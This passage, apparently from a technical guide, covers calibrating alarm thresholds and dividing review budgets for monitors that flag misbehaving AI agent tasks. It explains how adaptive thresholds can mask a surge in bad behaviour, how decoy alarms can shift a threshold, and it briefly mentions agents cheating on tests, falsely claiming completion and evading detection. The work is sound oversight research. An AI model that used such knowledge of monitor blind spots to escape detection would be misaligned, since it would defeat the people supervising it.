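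With 1,000 cases and the fifth-highest score as the threshold, one bad case at the top has less effect. The threshold becomes the fourth-highest harmless score, and the average false-positive rate drops from 0.5% to 0.4%. Five bad cases at the top would put the threshold above every harmless score in the sample. That could happen if one agent discovers a way around a restriction and uses it repeatedly. The monitor would then be unlikely to flag that trick, because the team has in effect calibrated it to treat the trick as normal.

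This kind of contamination lowers the false-positive rate, so a test on harmless cases would look better than usual. Only the detection rate suffers.

Fortunately, only the highest scores affect the threshold, so reviewers don't need to read the whole sample. They can work like this:

1. Draw 3,000 administration tasks at random and sort them by score.
2. Review them from the top down, setting aside any bad ones.
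3. Stop at the 21st harmless task and use its score as the threshold.

At a base rate of 1 in 4,000, the sample would contain about one bad task, so this should take around 22 reviews. Some of the unread tasks may also be bad, so the sample may contain slightly fewer than 3,000 harmless ones. But even if 1% of the sample were bad, the correct rank would still be the 21st. The shortcut works only for setting the threshold, and the team still can't count unread tasks as harmless when it estimates the detection rate.

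Each of those 22 decisions moves the threshold, so a second reviewer should check them. Wrongly removing a harmless task endangers the certificate more than wrongly keeping a bad one. Administrators often do legitimate things that look odd, and a reviewer new to the work might label them bad. If reviewers wrongly discarded the five highest-scoring harmless tasks from a sample of 1,000, the score they took as the fifth-highest would actually be the tenth-highest, and the chance of exceeding the 1% limit would rise from about 3% to 46%.

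### Chance or a real change?

A new threshold may perform differently from its target simply because the sample is small. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, and a detector scores how strongly a text shows it. A false positive is an ordinary text that the detector flags as watermarked.

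One experiment used 200 of 1,000 unwatermarked texts to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, then tested it on the other 800. Across 20 random splits, the false-positive rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%.

Samaraweera and Shekhar call this "drift", which is misleading, because every split used the same 1,000 texts and nothing had changed. For splits of this size, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about

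√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/800)) = 1.7 percentage points

The actual figure was 1.8, so sampling noise explains nearly all the variation. The detection rate also varied, averaging 78% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A certified threshold from 200 cases would have been the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, and its false-positive rate would have averaged 2.5%.

In the last step of the procedure, the team can check whether chance alone would explain its result. Suppose it sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 1,000 harmless calibration tasks, then scores 1,000 new harmless tasks from the following week. If the work hasn't changed and the team ranks all 2,000 tasks from highest score to lowest, the group each task comes from is like a coin toss. The false alarms are the new tasks that rank above the fifth calibration task. On average there will be five, and the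 chance of 12 or more is about 4%, so 12 false alarms would be a good reason to suspect that the work has changed again.

The team has to set the threshold before this test and use the test cases only once. If it changes the threshold after seeing the result, those cases become calibration cases, and it needs new ones to test the new threshold.

Several failures on the same test cases can also look like stronger evidence than they are. On one of Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, all 18 versions of the main monitor exceeded the 10% target, with average false-positive rates between 10.8% and 13.1%. But all 18 used the same 718 successful runs for calibration and the same other 718 for testing, so a single unlucky split could have raised all the rates together. Even the highest rate, 13.1%, is only about two standard deviations above the target.

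### Reusing old cases by reweighting them

Could the team avoid collecting new cases by adjusting the old ones? Sometimes it can. Each old case gets a weight, the density ratio:

weight = how common such cases are in the new work / how common they were in the old work

In the earlier example, build-script changes grew from 10% to 30% of coding tasks. Each old build-script case therefore gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1, or 3, and each old routine edit gets 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. With these weights, the false-positive rate at the old threshold is 2%, which is correct for the new mix. The team can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 1%.

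When the work doesn't divide neatly into types, the team can train a classifier on embeddings to tell old cases from new ones. If the two groups are the same size, an old case that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to use such weights in a rank rule. Leong explains that this method restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are accurate.

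It can't help with work unlike anything in the old data. No weight can turn code edits into evidence about server administration.

The method can also fail without any obvious sign, as it did for three of Leong's four safety classifiers. Leong tested a simplified version on three kinds of change, using 300 old cases and embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. With so many numbers and so few cases, the old-versus-new classifier could separate the two groups perfectly for those three safety classifiers. It scored every old case as completely unlike the new ones, so all the old cases got the lowest weight Leong allowed, 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, so the correction did very little.

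A common check on weights is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

A low effective sample size is a sign that a few heavily weighted cases dominate, which can cause trouble. For 300 equal weights, it is 300, the best possible value, so this check did not detect the method's failure.

Leong measured success by coverage, which is how often the method's set of plausible labels included the true one, with a target of 90%. For Llama Guard, a switch to jailbreak prompts cut coverage from 89% to 54%, and reweighting raised it by only two points. Coverage recovered to 88.5% when Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers, but the method failed again at 128.

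These results show that the weights collapsed, but they are weaker evidence about how well the repair works. Leong tested the compressed embeddings on only one kind of change. All the old cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the prompts. Coverage is also not the same as a false-positive rate.

Even the successful correction left an effective sample size of only about 20. As a rough guide, that is fewer than the 29 cases needed to certify a 10% limit. A team that tries reweighting should check both the weights and the effective sample size. If nearly all the weights are at the minimum, the team needs fresh cases.

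## Dividing the audit budget among task types

A team that can certify a 1% false-positive limit for administration still has to decide whether 1% is the right limit, because each review it uses there is one it can't use for coding. Depending on that choice, the team in the running example could find anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 of the 7 bad cases with the same monitor and the same 110 reviews a day.

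### Four ways to spend 110 reviews

Comparing the options requires the whole distribution of scores, not just the share above one threshold. We assume that scores for each group of tasks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless coding tasks, 0.77 for harmless administration tasks and 2.85 for bad tasks of either type. The old threshold is then 2.33, and the shares scoring above it are still 1% of harmless coding tasks, 6% of harmless administration tasks and 70% of bad tasks. As before, there are 6,000 coding tasks with 6 bad ones, and 4,000 administration tasks with 1 bad one.

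The team could use any of these rules:

- Arrival order: keep the old threshold and open alarms as they come in.
- One raised threshold: raise the threshold for all tasks to 2.78, which gives 110 alarms a day.
- Equal false-positive rates: set the threshold at 2.31 for coding and 3.08 for administration, so that 1.05% of harmless tasks of each type raise an alarm.
- Ranking by probability: open the 110 tasks that are most likely to be bad.

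| Rule | Coding reviews | Administration reviews | Detection in coding | Detection in administration | Bad cases found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 23 | 87 | 25% | 25% | 1.77 |
| One raised threshold | 20 | 90 | 53% | 53% | 3.71 |
| Equal false-positive rates | 67 | 43 | 71% | 41% | 4.65 |
| Ranking by probability | 96 | 14 | 75% | 26% | 4.79 |

Here "detection" means the share of bad cases that reviewers open. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) defines such a measure for monitors that raise more alarms than the team can review. It multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the share of alarms the team can review. If the monitor flags 70% of bad cases and the team reviews 110 of 304 alarms in arrival order, detection is 70% × 110 / 304, or 25%.

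Raising the single threshold doubles the number of bad cases found, because reviewers no longer check weak alarms while strong ones wait. But 90 of the 110 reviews still go to administration tasks, which have only one bad case a day. Giving each task type its own threshold corrects most of this imbalance. Ranking by probability then finds only about one more bad case a week, and it lowers detection in administration from 41% to 26%.

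Separate thresholds also need enough harmless cases of each type. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a limit on the overall false-positive rate doesn't protect every group of tasks, and that a team could give each group its own limit, but several of the paper's groups were too small for separate limits. In the example, ranking by probability gives administration tasks a false-positive rate of 0.33%. To certify a limit that low, the team would need about 900 harmless administration tasks, compared with 299 for a 1% limit.

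### How to rank by probability

The ranking comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds that a task is bad, given its score = odds before seeing the score × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common that score is among bad tasks divided by how common it is among harmless ones. With the normal distributions above, a task with score s has these odds of being bad:

coding: (1 / 999) × e^(2.85s − 4.06)

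administration: (1 / 3,999) × e^(2.08s − 3.76)

A coding task with a score of 3 has an 8.2% chance of being bad, but an administration task with the same score has only a 0.3% chance. Bad tasks are rarer in administration, and harmless administration tasks get high scores more often than harmless coding tasks do.

The team opens the task most likely to be bad first and works down the list until it runs out of reviews. The last task reviewed each day has about a 1 in 124 chance of being bad, which corresponds to a score of 2.16 in coding and 3.49 in administration. No other set of 110 tasks would contain more bad ones on average, because any replacement would be less likely to be bad. The team would find fewer bad tasks on average under the rule with equal false-positive rates, because it would open some administration tasks with a 1 in 288 chance of being bad and skip coding tasks with a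 chance of nearly 1 in 80.

Fraiman and Fraiman prove that this kind of rule is best under a limit on alarms. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reach a similar result for pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). If all violent crimes count equally and all detentions count equally, the best rule uses a single probability cutoff for everyone. Equalizing false-positive rates across groups generally requires a different cutoff for each group, which prevents fewer violent crimes for the same number of detentions.

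The best rule depends on the goal, though. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) aims to maximize correct decisions in a system that decides the clear cases automatically, which means sending reviewers the cases closest to a 50% probability. This would hardly change anything for the coding team, since only about one task a day has a probability above 50%. It would matter more with a monitor that was often nearly certain and could block tasks without human review.

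### When some bad cases do more harm

So far, every bad case has counted the same, but deleting a production database is worse than skipping a test. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to turn costs into a probability cutoff:

cutoff = (false alarm − correct pass) / (false alarm − correct pass + miss − correct alarm)

Each term is the cost of that outcome. Suppose a review costs r whatever the reviewer finds, letting a harmless task through costs nothing, missing a bad task costs H, and a review prevents all the harm. The cutoff is then r / H. Elkan warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline, so a review that finds a bad task still costs r.

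Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review. At the resulting cutoff of 2%, the coding team would review only 46 tasks a day and leave 64 of its 110 reviews unused. Using all 110 is justified only if missing a bad case is at least 124 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If it is much worse than that, the team should have more reviewers. Turan chose the ratio of 50 without measuring it, so each team needs to choose its own.

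With a fixed budget, the team can rank tasks by probability times harm. Suppose a bad administration task does ten times as much harm as a bad coding task. The team would then assign 72 reviews to administration and 38 to coding, and would detect 49% of bad administration tasks and 63% of bad coding tasks. Compared with ranking by probability alone, it would find fewer bad cases (4.25 a day) but prevent more harm (8.7 of the 16 units, up from 7.2).

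*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a related argument about people. It accepts different cutoffs for different groups if errors do more harm to one group, but not merely because the groups' base rates differ.

Reviews also differ in how much they can achieve. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of a review by multiplying the probability that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how serious the error is, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by value both picked almost only wrong answers, but reviewers could have corrected about 102 of those chosen by value, compared with 43 chosen by risk.

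The value ranking left more serious errors unread. It favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct from a table, over wrong conclusions, which aren't. The scores for seriousness and ease of repair were the researchers' own assumptions. If reviews take very different amounts of time, dividing each case's value by its review time is only a rule of thumb, and finding the best set of cases that fits the available time is a knapsack problem.

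For AI agents, how easily harm can be repaired often depends on timing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, attacks took a median of ten messages from the agent's first harmful step to completion when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, but only two when the instructions were planted in a tool's output. Reviewers who open such a case an hour later can investigate the attack but not prevent it, so an action still waiting for approval may deserve a higher place in the queue than a finished one that is equally likely to be harmful.

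### What happens if the base rate is wrong

The ranking depends on the team's estimate of the base rate in administration, which may be off by more than a factor of ten. The table shows the results of assuming each of three rates when the true rate is either 0.025%, as in the example, or 0.15%.

| Assumed base rate in administration | Administration reviews | Detection in administration | Found if the true rate is 0.025% (7 bad cases) | Found if the true rate is 0.15% (12 bad cases) |
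|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | 15% | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.025% | 14 | 26% | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.15% | 58 | 46% | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The number of administration reviews changes by a factor of 14, but the total number of bad cases found changes much less. Guessing too high reduces that total by at most 0.3 a day, while guessing too low can reduce it by 1.2. A team that is unsure should therefore favour the upper end of its range.

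Correcting the base rate isn't enough by itself. Elkan's correction formula assumes label shift, so applying it to the coding monitor's probabilities wouldn't account for harmless administration tasks scoring higher than harmless coding tasks. The team would spend more than half its reviews on administration and find about 4.4 bad cases instead of 4.8.

A team whose estimate is too low may be able to correct it from audit results. A team that assumed 0.01% would expect to find a bad administration task about every 16 days. If the true rate were 0.15%, it would find nearly one a day. However, this works only if bad administration tasks score as high as bad coding tasks, and nobody has checked that.

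### The case for minimum coverage

If the assumptions hold, ranking by probability finds as many bad cases as possible. Critics can still object to leaving detection in administration at 26%, because the assumptions are least reliable for new work. If bad administration tasks had an average score of 1.85 instead of 2.85, the ranking would detect only 5% of them, compared with 11% under equal false-positive rates.

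A ranking can also neglect a whole category without anyone intending it. In one run of the experiment by Park and colleagues, the value ranking left unread all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because its formula treated them as hard to fix. A severe type of misbehaviour could also go unread if it is rare or its scores are low.

Two papers add that offenders may respond to the review policy itself. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) therefore recommends equal error rates across groups. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) recommends a spending cap for each type of alert and a randomised order of priority.

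The usual compromise is to guarantee each task type a minimum number of reviews and rank the rest by probability. This can be cheap:

| Minimum for administration | Detection in administration | Bad cases found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None (14 reviews) | 26% | 4.79 |
| 30 reviews | 36% | 4.74 |
| 43 reviews | 41% | 4.65 |
| 76 reviews | 50% | 4.17 |

With a minimum of 30 reviews, the team catches one fewer bad case every 20 days, which seems reasonable for protection against a bad estimate. Detecting half the bad administration tasks would mean catching about four fewer bad cases a week overall. That could still be right if those tasks do far more harm, but then it is better to include the harm in the ranking, where others can see and dispute the assumption.

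Setting a minimum number of audits for each task type doesn't help much to catch bad tasks with low monitor scores if the team always audits the highest-scoring tasks, so some of the budget has to go to random audits.

### How much to reserve for random audits

Random audits have to come out of the same 110 reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) addresses a similar choice in its proposal to check whether people still understand the research that AI systems do for them. It leaves most of the selection to the auditors but recommends choosing a portion of the audits at random, or at random within each organisational unit, so that trends are meaningful. It reports that 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of all cases fail.

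Misbehaviour in the example is far less common, with a base rate of 0.07%, so 17 audits would have only about a 1% chance of finding any. For a 99% chance, the team needs about 6,600 audits at that rate, or 90 if 5% of tasks have gone wrong.

| Reserve | Random audits a day | Bad cases found by ranking, of 7 | Days to find a failure in 5% of tasks | Days to find a failure in 0.07% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
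| None | 0 | 4.79 | – | – |
| 10% | 11 | 4.70 | 9 | about 600 |
| 30% | 33 | 4.47 | 3 | about 200 |

With 10% of the audit budget held in reserve, reviewers miss one more bad case about every 11 days. With 30% in reserve, they miss one more every three days. The first few reviews given up would have caught few bad cases because they would have gone to the tasks at the bottom of the ranking.

A sensible plan would be to reserve 10% of the audit budget normally and 30% during the first weeks of a new task type, with most of the audits on the new work. The team shouldn't count these audits towards the minimum for administration. Even 33 random audits a day would cover less than 1% of the 4,000 administration tasks, so they would hardly ever catch the one bad task.

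### How a raised threshold can hide a shortage of reviewers

All the rules except arrival order produce exactly 110 alarms a day, which the team can clear by evening. If the workload doubled to 20,000 tasks, 14 of them bad, the team could raise its cutoff again and still clear every alarm by evening. The queue would look as healthy as before, but detection would fall from 68% to 59%, and missed bad cases would rise from about 2 a day to nearly 6.

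U.S. Bank did something like this for years. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, the bank configured its monitoring software to produce a set number of alerts each month. It had about 30 investigators, and the caps let it avoid hiring more. An employee's notes described the number of alerts as "based solely on staffing levels".

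The bank had good evidence of the problem because its staff regularly investigated samples of transactions just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity.

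FinCEN announced that the penalty included a $70 million payment to the Treasury. The Justice Department also sought an order requiring the bank to explain each year, for two years, why its staff and other resources were sufficient. A similar explanation would be useful from any review team, even one with no backlog.

The bank's test is worth copying, but a coding team can't expect such a clear result. Just below the team's cutoff, fewer than 1 in 100 tasks are bad, so a sample of 50 would usually contain none. The team therefore needs larger samples, or it can use the estimated distributions to calculate how many bad tasks it misses. It should report the detection rate for each task type next to the size of the queue, and record every threshold increase it made only to reduce the number of reviews.

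### How many reviews a detection target needs

To find out whether it has enough reviewers, the team can choose a detection target and work backward. It finds the thresholds that would meet the target and adds up the alarms those thresholds would raise in each task type.

The result depends heavily on whether the target applies to all bad cases together or to each task type:

| Detection target | Reviews a day if it applies overall | Reviews a day if it applies to each type |
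|---|---|---|
| 70% | 125 | 304 |
| 80% | 287 | 570 |
| 90% | 776 | 1,205 |

The team could therefore restore its original overall detection rate with just 15 more reviews a day, if it accepts poor coverage of administration. To detect 70% in administration as well, it would have to review every alarm from the old threshold. Each further gain in detection takes more reviews, because bad tasks with low scores are mixed in with many harmless ones.

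These totals don't include random audits. Reserving 10% of all reviews for random audits raises the daily total from 125 to 125 / 0.9, or about 139. At ten minutes each, these reviews take about 23 hours a day, which would require four people reviewing for six hours each. The team should repeat the calculation with its highest plausible base rate and allow for busy days.

Real scores won't follow a neat bell curve, so it is better to measure how detection rises with the number of reviews. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this for AI agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. Reviewing the 5% of runs that its detector ranked highest caught 51% of these cases, and reviewing the top 10% caught 72%. A team with 10,000 similar runs a day would therefore need almost 1,000 daily reviews to catch 70%. With the best language-model judge in the study, the top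 10% contained only 13% of the false claims, so improving the monitor can save far more work than a few extra reviewers could do. But these failures were common (half the runs in the detector's top 10% were real cases), so a team looking for rarer behaviour needs its own measurements.

More reviews also require more reviewers, or at least enough time for each case. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent this reviewer 72% of 125 actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent all of them. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires, so these percentages don't predict how a real team would perform. But they show how the same three people could have a worse detection rate if they had to open 304 alarms a day than if they had a shorter queue.

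## Thresholds that adjust continuously

A team that sets its thresholds to fit 110 reviews a day has to recalculate them whenever the tasks change. A program can do this automatically by raising the threshold a little after each case that triggers an alarm and lowering it by a much smaller amount after each case that doesn't. The long-run alarm rate then approaches a target without any labels. But the program responds to a surge in bad behaviour as it would to any other rise in alarms, by raising the threshold until the extra alarms disappear.

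### The update rule

After each case, the program calculates

new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − a)

where "alarm" is 1 if the case raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, a is the target alarm rate, and η (eta) is the step size. For 107 alarms in 10,000 coding tasks, a is 1.07%. With a step size of 0.1, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0989 and a quiet case lowers it by 0.0011, so one alarm offsets about 92 quiet cases. Four tasks might look like this, on the score scale from the previous section:

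| Task | Score | Threshold | Alarm | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.330 | no | 2.329 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.329 | yes | 2.428 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.428 | no | 2.427 |
| 4 | −0.85 | 2.427 | no | 2.426 |

Task 3 would have raised an alarm if it had arrived one place earlier. Whether a task gets a review now depends partly on what came just before it.

A larger step reacts faster to new work but makes the threshold less stable. These are rough figures from the same normal distributions:

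| Step size | Time to remove half the excess alarms after administration arrives | Usual range of the false-positive rate on unchanged coding work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 hours | 0.95% to 1.03% |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 18 minutes | 0.7% to 1.4% |

With a step size of 1, one alarm would raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.32, where the monitor flags only 32% of bad cases.

### Adaptive conformal inference

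The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that give a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the set after each miss and narrow it after each success. They don't move the threshold directly. They move a working error rate, α, and then use the (1 − α) quantile of recent scores as the threshold:

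new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

For a monitor, an alarm takes the place of a miss, and γ (gamma) is the step size.

In one test, the method predicted stock price volatility with a target miss rate of 10%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to the target over two-year windows. Gibbs and Candès show four stocks for which the fixed method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

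Their step size, 0.005, would be too large for the coding monitor. With a 1% target, each alarm lowers α by about half a percentage point, so three alarms in quick succession take α below zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the monitor can't raise another alarm for about 97 cases.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this by moving the threshold itself, as in the coding example. They also correct more strongly when past errors have piled up and forecast the next scores, two ideas borrowed from industrial controllers. They tested this on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target of 20% misses. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast ranges missed eight times and the controlled ones three times. A coding team could use such a forecast to raise its threshold just before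 a batch of nightly scripts that always score high.

### What the guarantee covers

Adding up all the updates gives a simple identity:

alarms above target so far = (threshold now − threshold at the start) / η

After the administration tasks arrive, the threshold rises by 0.46 and settles at about 2.79. With a step size of 0.01, the team therefore gets about 46 alarms above the target in total, instead of 198 every day.

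The same identity leads to the guarantee. The threshold can't climb far beyond the highest possible score, because nothing up there raises an alarm and it starts to fall again. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that for scores with a range of B, after T cases,

distance between the average alarm rate and a ≤ (B + η) / (η × T)

This bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary has chosen, but it is loose. If scores span 10 points and the step size is 0.01, the average is certain to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after a million cases, or 100 days.

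The paper also proves that with a fixed step size, the threshold never settles, even on unchanging data. Given unlimited time, it will repeatedly reach levels that flag everything or nothing. A team using small steps is unlikely ever to see these extremes, but the smaller swings in the table above will be a daily problem. A step size that shrinks over time lets the threshold settle. The team can reset the step size to a larger value after a drift alarm and keep the long-run guarantee, as long as resets are infrequent.

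The monitor could meet its target on average over 100 days and still have some very bad days, such as no alarms on Monday and 214 on Tuesday. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, warn that a satisfactory running average can hide severe errors at particular times. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) offers bounds over shorter periods, but needs further assumptions to infer from them how far the threshold is from the right one.

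The guarantee doesn't cover individual task types either. At a threshold of 2.79, more than 80% of alarms come from administration, as they did when the team raised a single threshold by hand. A separate threshold for each type fixes this only if the team chooses a sensible target for each. The formula also doesn't include the detection rate.

### How a steady alarm count hides a surge

Return to the original workload of 10,000 coding tasks, and suppose the share of bad ones rises from 0.1% to 2%, perhaps because a new model has learned to cheat on tests. The bad tasks score as they did before. If the threshold adjusts to keep alarms at 107 a day, this happens:

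| | Before | After, threshold fixed | After, threshold adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks a day | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.95 |
| Alarms a day | 107 | 238 | 107 |
| Bad tasks that raise an alarm | 7 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 92 (46%) |
| Precision | 6.5% | 59% | 86% |

The dashboard still shows 107 alarms, but the number of bad tasks that raise no alarm has risen from 3 to 108 a day. Reviewers can see the change immediately in the precision, because about six in seven alarms are now bad cases, up from one in 15.

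The higher threshold is a reasonable use of 110 reviews. With it, the team finds 92 of the 200 bad tasks, compared with only about 65 if it kept the old threshold and opened alarms in order of arrival. But the team loses a warning, because the old threshold's queue of 238 alarms would have forced someone to ask what had happened and whether to stop the new model.

Attackers can also exploit the adjustment. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, describes an attacker who feeds a system slightly unusual data until its threshold has moved far enough to miss the real attack. With a step size of 0.01, the coding threshold would rise by about 0.5 if 50 harmless decoy tasks raised alarms in quick succession. Detection would fall from 70% to 51% until the threshold came down again.

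Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, saw a related effect in simulated network traffic. Their rule calculates the threshold from the volume of traffic, to keep alarms at or below one a minute on average. Traffic nearly doubled during the attack, so the rule became stricter about what it flagged. It flagged 0.21% of attack records with 32% precision, while a fixed threshold with the same target flagged 0.40% with 86% precision. The researchers attribute the drop in precision to the way they merged the attack with ordinary traffic. But they also point out that an attacker could increase traffic on purpose, and they recommend a separate detector for traffic volume.

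### Adjusting only for harmless alarms

The team could instead count only the alarms that reviewers found harmless, with a target of 100 a day. This rule responds to a change in harmless work but hardly at all to a surge in bad work:

| What moves the threshold | Administration arrives | Bad coding tasks rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 305 alarms, 70% detection | 238 alarms, 70% detection |
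| All alarms | 107 alarms, 52% detection | 107 alarms, 46% detection |
| Harmless alarms only | 104 alarms, 52% detection | 240 alarms, 70% detection |

A threshold set on harmless cases does something close to this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that such a threshold fixes the false-positive rate regardless of how common misuse is. The surge now overloads the reviewers, but everyone can see it.

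Reviewers' mistakes weaken this protection. If reviewers wrongly cleared 30% of the bad cases during the surge, the program would count those as harmless alarms and raise the threshold to about 2.5, where 64% of bad cases trigger an alarm.

A rule could also hold precision constant. The method of Humbert and colleagues controls the share of errors among selected cases, which for a monitor would be the share of alarms that are false. But the team could then no longer use a change in precision as a warning. To keep precision at 6.5% during the surge, the rule would have to lower the threshold until there were about 3,000 alarms a day. To notice that something has changed, the team needs to track a number that the rule doesn't hold constant.

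Adjusting the threshold to limit missed bad cases would be better still. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) does this for a system that detects unfamiliar images. People label every flagged image and a random share of the rest, and the threshold moves to keep the miss rate below a limit such as 5%. (The paper calls these misses false positives because it treats a normal image as a positive.) When the kind of unfamiliar image changes, the miss rate can exceed the limit for a while.

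This is far too slow for rare misbehaviour. With 100 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 27,000 bad cases before its margin of error falls to five percentage points. At ten bad cases a day, collecting them would take more than seven years.

### Late and missing labels

An alarm count is available at once, but a reviewer's verdict may take hours. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) handles late outcomes by updating on the result of a decision made several steps earlier. Because of this delay, the rule keeps correcting for a problem it may already have fixed. By a standard result from control theory, a step size of 0.1 would make the coding threshold swing back and forth without settling if verdicts came more than about 85 minutes late. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is about 14 hours, so a team that reviews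 alarms the next day needs a step size smaller than 0.01.

Missing labels can do more damage. During the surge, harmless-only adjustment produces 240 alarms a day, of which reviewers open 110 and find about 46 harmless. If the program counts only those 46 as false alarms, its count is well below the target of 100, so it lowers the threshold. Reviewers still open only 110 alarms a day as the queue grows, so the threshold keeps falling until there are more than 2,000 alarms a day.

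*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) corrects for this with the same inverse-probability weights that a team needs for random audits with uneven sampling rates. If reviewers open a random 110 of 240 alarms, each harmless alarm they find counts as about 2.2 harmless alarms. A team that opens the highest-scoring alarms first would need a separate random sample of alarms to adjust the threshold.

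### A test on a language-model safety monitor

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for a monitor that gets few labels. A small language model sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. For each prompt, the method either gave a set of plausible classes or requested the true one, and it received no feedback on whether its sets were right. After each request, it calculated how well every candidate threshold would have done and gave more weight to the better ones.

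The researchers had trained the model only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on adversarial rewrites, which are harmful requests reworded to evade a safeguard. The method selected about 5% of prompts for labeling. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, gave smaller sets for the same coverage (the share of sets that include the true class), but the researchers found the gap surprisingly small.

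With 64 candidate thresholds and a coverage setting of 75%, measured coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72%, but the formula guaranteed only about 48%. The guarantee also holds only if nobody chooses later prompts in response to what the monitor does, which isn't safe to assume about an agent trying to avoid detection.

This test measured coverage across 14 classes, not false alarms on agent transcripts, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a coding team. The labeling workload is easier to estimate. Over a million tasks, the recommended label rate is 1%, or 100 a day, which would use nearly the whole audit budget. At a base rate of 0.1%, those labels would include a bad case only once every ten days.

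### Safeguards

If a team lets its threshold move, it should set a floor and a ceiling, say 2.2 and 2.5. During the surge, the threshold would stop at 2.5, and alarms would rise to about 188 a day. These limits deliberately break the long-run guarantee, because a threshold stuck at its ceiling and a growing queue clearly signal that someone needs to investigate. The program also has to cap the stored value, not just the threshold it applies. Otherwise, with a step size of 0.01, the stored value would keep climbing during a week-long surge and hold the threshold at the ceiling for about two weeks afterwards.

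The old threshold should keep running in parallel as a fixed reference. Nobody has to review the extra cases above it, but the program counts them. In the surge, this count rises from 107 to 238 on the first day, while the official alarm count stays the same. Leong similarly kept the drift detector's reference scores fixed so that the detector wouldn't adapt to the change it was supposed to find.

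A jump in precision should stop the adjustment and bring in a person. The coding team normally finds about 7 bad cases a day and would find 15 or more by chance only about twice a year, so 15 in a day is a reasonable trigger. Even if bad cases only tripled to 0.3%, reviewers would find about 20 a day.

The person who takes over can tell the surge from the arrival of administration tasks by reviewing a random sample of 20 cases that score between the frozen threshold and the current one. In the surge, about 37% of those cases are bad, so the sample would contain around seven bad cases. After administration tasks arrive, fewer than 1% are bad, so the sample would probably contain none. In the surge, the team should restore the old threshold, find more reviewers and consider pausing the system. For administration tasks, it can set a separate threshold.

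None of this helps if the new bad cases score like harmless ones. Only about 2 of the 190 extra bad tasks would then raise an alarm, and neither precision nor the frozen count would change noticeably. The team would have to rely on random audits, which would find the surge quickly at a base rate of 2%. Eleven audits a day would find the first bad case after about five days on average.

### When scheduled recalibration is better

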